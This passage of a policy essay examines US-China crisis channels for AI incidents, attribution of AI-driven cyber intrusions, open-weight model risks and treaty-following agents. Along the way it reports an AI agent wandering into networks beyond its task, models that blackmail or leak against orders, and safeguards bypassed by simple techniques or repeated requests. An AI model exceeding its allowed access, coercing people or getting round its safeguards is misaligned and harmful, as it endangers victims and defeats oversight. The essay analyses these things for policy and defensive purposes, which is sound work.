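The same can happen in the other direction. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so American hackers trying to stop conventional DF-26s from hitting a base might enter a network that also serves nuclear ones. China has fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and more reason to fear losing them in a first strike. It might respond by moving its missiles out of their garrisons. Washington could take that as preparation for a launch, and the crisis could escalate without either side intending it.

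As in a power grid, an intruder here can cause alarm without breaking anything, but the victim cannot wait weeks to learn whether the intruder is a spy or a saboteur. A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the two continents, so leaders who fear an attack have only minutes to decide.

AI agents could also reach such a system by accident. The OpenAI agent in Australia moved from one health agency to another because it was looking for an answer. Similarly, if an American officer approved an operation against the network behind a regional air-defence radar, the agent could follow a connection from there into China's early-warning system. A person would have started the attack, as Sisson's rule requires, but nobody would have chosen to attack the early-warning system. The rule would also need to limit where the agent may go after a person has approved its first target.

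Both countries are also likely to put more AI into their nuclear systems over the next decade, according to Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, both in communications and warning and in support for leaders' decisions. Scholars worry that people will be less directly involved in those decisions, though many of them also think AI could improve stability in some ways. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that judging the risks and benefits requires looking at a country's whole nuclear posture, including its forces, doctrine and command arrangements. For example, a warning tool that gives one country's leaders more time might only make a hasty decision feel safer in a country that plans to launch quickly.

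A red line against attacking NC3 would require each military to give up targets that could matter a great deal in a conventional war. Each would also have an incentive to label ordinary military equipment as NC3. Because governments keep secret which cables, satellites and computers belong to NC3, a foreign commander could cross the line without knowing it. Sisson's version avoids some of these problems by regulating who starts an attack instead of banning the attack.

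### What a working channel needs

A government can only warn another about an incident it knows of. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Australia what its security team already knew, and no law required it to tell Australia at all. Unless Washington requires companies to report incidents, American officials may first learn of an American company's accident from Chinese officials through the channel. Beijing has more direct power over its companies, but a manager who expects punishment for losing control of an agent has a reason to delay reporting it in the hope that nobody noticed.

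The two governments also have to decide what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in comments to the news agency AFP whether the term includes a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents. If that refers to damage, the Medicare intrusion would not qualify, and neither would an agent that stayed inside a control network without disrupting it. A threshold based on which network was entered, as in the illustrative clause, would better prevent miscalculation. Each government would notify the other whenever an AI system run from its territory had entered a network in an agreed list of sectors without permission. The list could start with Jiang's sectors of energy, finance and health care, with military command systems added.

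A reporting threshold based on where an incident occurs still needs a limit. Criminals also use AI, and a duty to report every AI-assisted break-in would make the few important calls easy to miss. The channel could handle only cases in which a system operated by a known company or agency has acted outside its instructions. Police and computer emergency teams could handle ordinary crime.

The channel also depends on who answers it. In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department covers AI. In the United States, the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility, and the Treasury has led the recent talks. A trade negotiator who receives a call about a misbehaving AI agent will need an engineer who can read a log and a lawyer who can order a company to shut the agent down. At the Geneva meeting, the two countries sent people who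 could not answer each other's questions.

Staff get better at using a crisis channel with practice. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". The United States and the Soviet Union developed such a habit through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which they agreed to set up in 1987. Officers there work around the clock and exchange routine notices, for example of missile tests, so a message during a crisis comes from a familiar counterpart. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* suggests joint or parallel exercises on AI-related scenarios. The comparison of testing methods that Bessent expects would also introduce the two countries' engineers to one another.

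A useful notice may reveal secrets. The logs of a stray agent can show its capabilities, its tools and how its developer tests it, and American officials are trying to keep their lead over China in this technology. If the agent belonged to an intelligence service, the notice would expose an operation. China may also treat a loss of control as a domestic political secret because, as Lonergan points out, Beijing sees AI as a danger to Communist Party rule as well as to international security.

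Much of what a victim needs is less sensitive, though. A government could share when the agent entered, which addresses it used, which accounts it opened and which files it changed, while withholding the model, the prompts and the test results. The test file that OpenAI reported in the Medicare case was this kind of detail, because Services Australia could look for it on its own server.

These details prove that the caller knows about the intrusion, but not that it was an accident, because an attacker would know them too. To show that it was an accident, a government has to do something an attacker would not want to do, such as listing every system the agent had entered, including those the victim had not discovered, and explaining how to shut it out. A saboteur who had spent months gaining access to a grid would lose that access by giving such a notice. Few attackers would accept that, so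 B could give the notice much more weight than a bare telephone call. This works best for intrusions that have not yet done damage. After a blackout, an attacker already has what he wanted and loses little by giving up access.

### Unanswered calls

The best argument against the channel is that existing hotlines between China and the United States have tended to fail in a crisis. Their presidents have had a direct line since 1998, and their defence ministries have had one since 2008.

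On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged EP-3 landed on the island, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them, although a direct line between the two presidents had existed for three years.

In August 2022 Beijing suspended the military hotline after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The hotline was still suspended when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States in early 2023. An American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February, and China refused the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers. The governments agreed to restore the channel that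 November, but have made little use of it.

Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies attributes the silence to how China's government works. Low-ranking officers may not improvise, and nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which, she writes, "may take days if not longer". If she is right, a new telephone line will not help much. The Chinese official answering it would need advance permission to say that an incident is under investigation.

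An unreliable line also changes what B can infer from silence. In the earlier calculation, A reported 80% of its accidents and sent a false notice for 30% of its attacks. Suppose only half of A's messages get through before B has to decide, because A's officials are waiting for approval or nobody in B answers. Out of 1,000 nights, B receives 320 honest notices and 30 false ones. It hears nothing on the other 650 nights, and A has attacked on 170 of them.

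P(deliberate, given notice) = 30 / 350 ≈ 8.6%

P(deliberate, given silence) = 170 / 650 ≈ 26%

A notice that arrives is as informative as before, but it arrives half as often. Silence now raises B's suspicion only from 20% to 26%, compared with 47% when the line was reliable. A government that knows its rival is slow should read very little into a few hours without a call. The danger is that a government will expect a prompt answer because a hotline exists, and take the delay as a sign of guilt.

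The balloon incident also shows how an explanation can fail to reassure the other side. On 3 February 2023, the day before the shoot-down, China's foreign ministry expressed regret and said publicly that the balloon was a civilian weather-research airship that winds had blown off course. American officials were sure it was a spy balloon. They later told reporters that winds might have pushed it off its planned route, and in June the Pentagon said it had not collected intelligence while over the United States. China's claim about the winds may therefore have been true, but it came with a cover story about the balloon's purpose and nothing the Americans could check. Similar statements sent through an AI channel would not reassure anyone.

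Supporters can answer that both cases began with espionage, which neither China nor the United States was willing to discuss honestly. They can argue that if a company's agent escapes its control, the company's government may have nothing to hide and will want to explain. That is plausible when relations are calm. During a confrontation over Taiwan, though, Beijing might cut the channel to show its anger, as it did in 2022, just when an accident was most likely to look like an attack.

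### Competition and verification

The rivalry over AI also works against the channel. Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented in foreign data centres. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China threatened countermeasures. Because the AI talks grew out of the trade talks, a dispute over chips could end both. But Bessent and He Lifeng have kept the trade talks going through many disputes, while the dialogue that Washington ran through its security officials in 2024 has disappeared. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve discussions, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

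The dialogue and the channel have no verification or enforcement, so no inspector will check whether either country reports its accidents, and neither will be penalized for failing to do so. Lonergan acknowledges this and adds that they would not slow either country's work on AI or change the balance between the two. She argues that critics should judge them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, and ask whether they make the rivals less opaque to each other.

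Her distinction answers the objection about verification fairly well. A limit on missiles needs inspectors because a country that secretly builds more gains an advantage over one that complies. A country that fails to report a company's accident gains almost nothing and risks retaliation for something it did not intend. Its rival needs to be able to check the notices it receives, but does not need to know whether every accident was reported.

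But the unanswered calls of 2001 and 2023 are failures even by Lonergan's standard, which judges a confidence-building measure by whether it produces communication. The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked partly because the Soviet and American navies reviewed minor incidents every year. Washington and Beijing could do the same with AI by reporting small intrusions while relations are good. Then, when American officials had to interpret a delay in a crisis, they would already know how long Beijing takes to reply.

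## Copied software: NotPetya, the CrowdStrike outage and open-weight models

A hotline between Washington and Beijing helps only if one of the governments can find out whose AI agent caused the incident. Governments can usually trace ships and satellites to their operators, but software is harder to trace. It costs almost nothing to copy and can cross a border unnoticed. One program can have thousands of operators in dozens of countries, and some may still be running it years after the developer has lost track of them.

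A recent example is ARTEX, a hacking tool that its developer published in the summer of 2026 for anyone to download. It connects to a language model of the user's choice, which then breaks into networks step by step. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the developer meant it for authorised security tests, but attackers were using it by August. The developer deleted the original on 8 October but, unlike a commander recalling a ship, could not withdraw the copies that other people had already made and altered. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reported that the developer also denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool.

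The lawyer Simon Chesterman warned in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021) that it might be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any particular jurisdiction. Due regard, consultation and notification all assume such a link, because each requires a state to do something about activities under its control. Two incidents with ordinary software show what happens when the link is missing or is established late.

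### NotPetya, 2017

On 27 June 2017, hackers sent out malware known as NotPetya through the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian program for filing taxes. Inside a company, it copied itself from machine to machine using stolen passwords and an attack tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency that spring. According to one Ukrainian security firm, it brought down a large bank's network in 45 seconds. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the files.

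Microsoft detected NotPetya on more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine and then in 64 other countries. It spread through the internal networks of companies with Ukrainian offices. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. The malware also reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. A White House assessment put the damage worldwide at more than $10 billion.

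Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya on 15 February 2018, 233 days after the attack. Russia denied it. Western governments responded with statements, sanctions and, in 2020, criminal charges.

Russia would not have issued a warning even under a duty to notify, because doing so would have meant admitting responsibility. Prior consultation is even less plausible. Other parties could have given useful notice, and Microsoft did. On 14 March, 105 days before the attack, it published a fix for the flaw that the leaked tool exploited, but many companies had not installed it. Hackers had also been hiding a back door in M.E.Doc's updates since April. If the software's maker had found it and warned its customers, those customers could have cut the connection. NotPetya spread so fast that a notice would have been of little use unless it was sent before 27 June.

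The attack was also hard to interpret. The ransom demand suggested criminals and the choice of Ukraine suggested Russia, but the damage at the Russian oil company Rosneft seemed to point away from Russia. Insurers later refused to pay the American drug maker Merck, arguing that NotPetya was an act of war, and New Jersey courts ruled against the insurers. Governments could spend months on attribution because the malware had stopped spreading, but they would not have had that time if it had disabled an air-defence network.

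### The CrowdStrike update, 2024

CrowdStrike, an American company, sells security software that customers install on all their computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it sent Windows machines a small file of new rules for detecting intruders. The rules referred to 21 pieces of data, but the installed program supplied only 20, so it tried to read memory it had no access to and crashed Windows. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

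CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had disabled about 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and emergency call centres in several American states lost service. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the cost to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

Less than six hours after the update, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, announced that the outage was not a cyberattack. His claim was easy to believe because customers could test part of it. CrowdStrike identified the faulty file, and affected machines worked again once engineers deleted it. This showed that the file had caused the crashes but not that they were accidental, since a saboteur inside the company could have sent the same file. Few people suspected sabotage, however, because CrowdStrike was American and the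 United States was among the countries worst affected.

The pattern of victims could have misled a government that did not yet know the cause. China and Russia were almost unharmed because few organisations there used CrowdStrike. American, British and Australian airports failed within the same few hours while Chinese and Russian airports kept working, which is also what a Chinese or Russian attack would have looked like.

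CrowdStrike sent out files of this kind several times a day, too often for consultation to have prevented the outage. Due regard could have limited the damage if it had meant sending each file to a few customers first. If the company had started with 1% of the machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases, which leave the last machines to receive a file exposed longest to the new attacks it is meant to block.

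### One flaw in 10,000 copies

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. Suppose that 10,000 copies of one agent work for power companies, hospitals and banks around the world. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of doing something harmful, and the copies fail independently, the expected number of incidents is:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 a year

Suppose instead that the copies are reliable except for one flaw they all share, such as misreading a rare error message. The flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being triggered, and when it is, every copy fails at once. The expected number of failures is still 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 a year, but the two cases are very different for a government, which would now face either no failures in a year or 10,000 at once.

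| | Independent faults | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of incidents a year | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) | About 3 | About 316 |
| Chance of a year with no incident | About 1 in 22,000 | 99.9% |
| What officials see | One site failing somewhere every five weeks or so | Nothing for years, then 10,000 sites failing together |

If faults were independent, officials would see about 30 incidents in three years and learn what an accident looks like. With a shared flaw, the agent would probably have no incidents for decades, so officials would have no such experience before the first one, which would also be the largest.

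Suppose 500 of the copies are in B, the state in the blackout scenario, and all of them shut down in the same minute. If B's analysts assume that copies fail independently, they will rule out an accident and conclude that somebody attacked. If they know about shared flaws, they have to compare two unlikely events. Assume that a coordinated attack would look the same and that B also puts its yearly chance at 1 in 1,000:

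P(attack, given simultaneous failure) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.001) = 50%

During a confrontation, B might think an attack ten times as likely, and the flaw no less likely than before. The result would then rise to 0.01 / 0.011, or about 91%.

B can best distinguish a shared flaw from an attack by checking what happened in other countries. A shared flaw would stop copies in A and in neutral states at the same moment, whereas an attacker would normally avoid harming its own side. B can ask the neutral states, which it may trust more than A. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because NotPetya damaged a Russian company and the CrowdStrike outage left whole countries unaffected by accident.

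Unrelated faults can also coincide. In November 2026 the United States had several failures within a few days, including problems on a National Security Agency network, banking outages, a Microsoft Outlook outage and a nationwide halt to flight departures. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) reports that an upgrade caused the halt to flights and that, according to an FBI official, ARTEX did not appear to be connected to any of the failures. If ten independent incidents fall at random over a year, there is about a 12% chance that at least two will happen on the same day.

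### Who can foresee harm, and who can stop it

How well the proposed duties work depends on how much control the developer keeps.

| | Model hosted by its developer | Copy installed at a customer or a military | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can foresee harm | The developer, if it examines its records | The developer knows the model, and the operator knows what it is connected to | The developer, in general terms before release; afterwards each operator, for its own copy |
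| Who can stop it | The developer, for all users at once | The operator; the developer only if it has kept remote access | Each operator, for its own copy |
| Who could consult other states | The developer's government | The operator's government, with the developer's help | The developer's government before release; afterwards the operator's, if it knows who the operator is |

When a developer hosts a model on its own servers and users reach it over the internet, the developer can monitor use, ban users and withdraw the model. OpenAI had this control over the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, but it took up to 54 days to notice the entry.

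When customers install their own copy of a model, no single party knows both its flaws and how it is used. The developer may have tested it thoroughly but not know that a utility has connected it to a dam's controls, while the utility does not know the model's flaws. A military would probably run its copy on a classified network that the developer cannot see. Installed copies are also the most exposed to a failure like the CrowdStrike outage, because the developer may be able to send a faulty update to every customer but not repair the machines remotely.

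A developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses control of the model. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which could monitor users and cut them off, but a user who loses access can download the weights and run the model privately.

The cyberattacks on French supermarkets in October 2026 show that an AI model's origin may reveal little about who used it. The attackers spoiled food in about 700 shops by changing settings on internet-connected refrigerator controllers, and also hit the public blood bank. France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard. On 12 November Bessent said that the Iranians had used a Chinese AI model (The Straits Times, *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*). *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that Chinese state media denied this and that nobody had independently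 confirmed it. *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026) quoted a Chinese academic who objected that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence.

If Bessent was right, the developer, the operator and the victim were in three different countries. A call from Paris to Beijing would have reached a government that probably knew nothing about the operation. Publicly naming the model's country of origin can also shift blame from the state that carried out an attack to one that may only be where the developer is based.

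### How far open-weight models trail

This loss of control matters more as open-weight models become more capable. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that the best open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI compared two leading open-weight models with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks and in simulated attacks on company networks. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The simulated networks had no defenders, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks on well-protected systems.

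The open models were also cheaper to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it above GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. When tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in about 20 cases.

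By September, GLM-5.3 was available. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that it can build complete attacks on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could in April. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100% of the time. They published this for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with GLM's developer, so their judgement of the risk deserves some caution. The estimate of the gap does not depend on their work, since Barry and AISI reached similar estimates by different methods.

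Models released a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. AISI later built a harder simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models broke through in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so an open-weight model of similar skill would appear between January and April 2027 if the lag of 4 to 7 months held. AISI warned in its earlier comparison that the lag may not predict how soon open models will match the largest recent jumps.

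### Consulting before release

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, so one remedy is to apply the duty before release. The illustrative clause modelled on the Outer Space Treaty requires consultation before a risky activity begins, and a protocol could count publishing the weights of a highly capable model as such an activity. The developer would first offer the model only through its own servers. Several governments would test it with its safeguards removed, because some users will remove them. The developer's government would then tell other states what the model can do and when the weights will be published, and utilities and hospitals could use the time before publication to repair their systems.

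Kimi K3 is a partial precedent for foreign governments testing a model before its weights are published. Its developer, Moonshot AI, made the model available on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, so two foreign governments assessed a Chinese model within a week. But Moonshot had no duty to wait for them, and the eleven days between launch and the planned release of the weights are too short for repairs. Companies had already had 105 days to fix the flaw that helped NotPetya do most of its damage.

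A longer interval can help defenders. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations before any wider release, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. However, finding a flaw is quicker than getting every hospital to install the fix.

States may well not accept the duty. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, while the leading American companies keep theirs closed, so Beijing could see the duty as a way to delay its companies. Washington has little to offer in return, since its voluntary reviews of new models leave out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Australia's planned rules may have to rely on an assessment before release, but one country can't delay a release in another.

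Chesterman explains why voluntary restraint worked better among biologists, who agreed in 1975 on limits for gene-splicing experiments. Almost all of them worked at public institutions, and most of the leading researchers could meet in one place. AI developers are scattered and compete with each other, which makes any norm hard to monitor. He proposes an international agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspection would be harder than it is for uranium, which can be weighed, because inspectors cannot count the copies of a file.

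A test before release also covers only what the model can do at that time. Someone may later train it further or connect it to a tool that did not exist when the weights were released. ARTEX, which contains no model of its own, made existing open and closed models more useful for break-ins. The FBI said in its alert that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours.

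### Duties on operators and reports of shared flaws

States can regulate the operators of AI agents more easily than they can regulate copies of the models. Whether a model is hosted, installed or open-weight, a state can require a bank, a utility or an army unit that runs an agent to keep logs, limit which networks the agent can reach and have somebody on duty who can switch it off. These requirements also fit the law of attribution, under which a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whoever trained the model they used.

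The duty would not reach criminals, though, and small operators may not understand the agent well enough to foresee what it will do.

States could also discourage critical operators from all using the same model. Suppose the 10,000 copies were split evenly among four unrelated models, each with its own 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a shared failure. The average would still be ten incidents a year. A mass failure would be four times as likely, about 1 in 250 per year, but it would affect a quarter as many sites, and unaffected hospitals and power companies could take over some of the work. The benefit depends on the models being unrelated, and models built from the same open-weight model may inherit the same flaw.

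When a developer finds a shared flaw, it should tell every operator and every government at once. CrowdStrike's notice is a good example because it let customers check the file's time stamp to see whether they had the faulty version. The developer of an installed model could publish a digital fingerprint of each affected version, so that foreign governments could confirm for themselves that the agents that failed in their hospitals were copies of that version.

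This works less well with open-weight models, because any alteration changes the fingerprint and the developer has no list of operators to contact. A public notice, like the FBI's alert about ARTEX with its advice for organisations everywhere, would still reach many of them. But attackers could also use the notice to find the flaw. The developer therefore has to judge whether operators are likely to repair the flaw before criminals exploit it, and will sometimes be wrong.

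### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Another approach is to build the duty into the agent. In *Treaty-Following AI*, legal scholars propose that states deploy agents that generally obey instructions but refuse any action that would breach a particular treaty. They argue that an agent loyal to its government but indifferent to law might break a treaty without orders because it calculates that doing so will help its government. Other governments could not tell whether somebody had ordered the breach, and might assume each time that somebody had. A government that meant to keep its promises would then struggle to prove it.

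If B trusted the refusals, it could be more confident that A's military had not caused a blackout. The agent would also refuse as quickly as it acts, even when governments have no time to consult. For example, a treaty-following defence system could decline to shut down a server it had identified as a hospital's.

But the agent would first have to recognise the hospital, and the treaty would have to be specific enough to apply. "Do not enter networks in these sectors without permission" is fairly clear. "Due regard" would require the agent to weigh its government's aims against another state's interests, as the judges did in the Chagos case, and two agents could reach different answers. The proposal's supporters acknowledge that it is difficult to make AI systems obey any constraints reliably, and cite tests in which leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked information, often against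 direct orders. If a treaty-following agent misread a clause, every copy of it would make the same mistake.

B would also need to know that A's military uses the treaty-following version. A could show foreign inspectors one model and deploy another. The proposal may reduce the need to watch what agents do, but somebody would still have to verify which agents are running.

The proposal covers only agents that states deploy, so it would not apply to the company in the blackout scenario or to OpenAI's Medicare agent. Developers could train similar refusals into commercial models, but AISI explains that this training is often easy to reverse once someone has the weights, as users of open-weight models do. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by repeating the request.

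This limit is less of a problem when the goal is to prevent accidents. A power company that wants its agent to stay out of foreign networks has no reason to remove the refusal, so its copy would keep the protection. Those who remove it mostly want the agent to do something it would otherwise refuse, and no built-in rule will stop them. Built-in refusals could therefore make accidents rarer even with open-weight models, but they would do little against sabotage.

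### The case for open release

Restricting open-weight models would also sacrifice some benefits. AISI notes that organisations can run these models privately without sending data to the developer, adapt them to their own work and rely on them not to change or disappear. Researchers can also examine them in ways that a closed model does not allow. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points can be true, because a well-staffed technology company can start using an open model much sooner than a hospital can.

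Open weights can also remove a cause of suspicion between states. If B's hospitals depend on a model that a company in A hosts, B may wonder after every failure whether A's government caused it, and in a crisis A could order the company to cut B off. B has less reason for suspicion if it runs its own copy and trusts how the model was trained. But it may not be able to rule out that someone trained the model to misbehave in response to a hidden signal.

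Open weights also help B's investigators. If an open-weight agent has entered the grid and they can recover its instructions, they can run the same model with those instructions in a replica of their network and measure how often it cuts the power without being told to. If this happens in 3 runs out of 100, B has its own evidence that an accident is possible. With a closed model, B would have to ask A's company to run the test.
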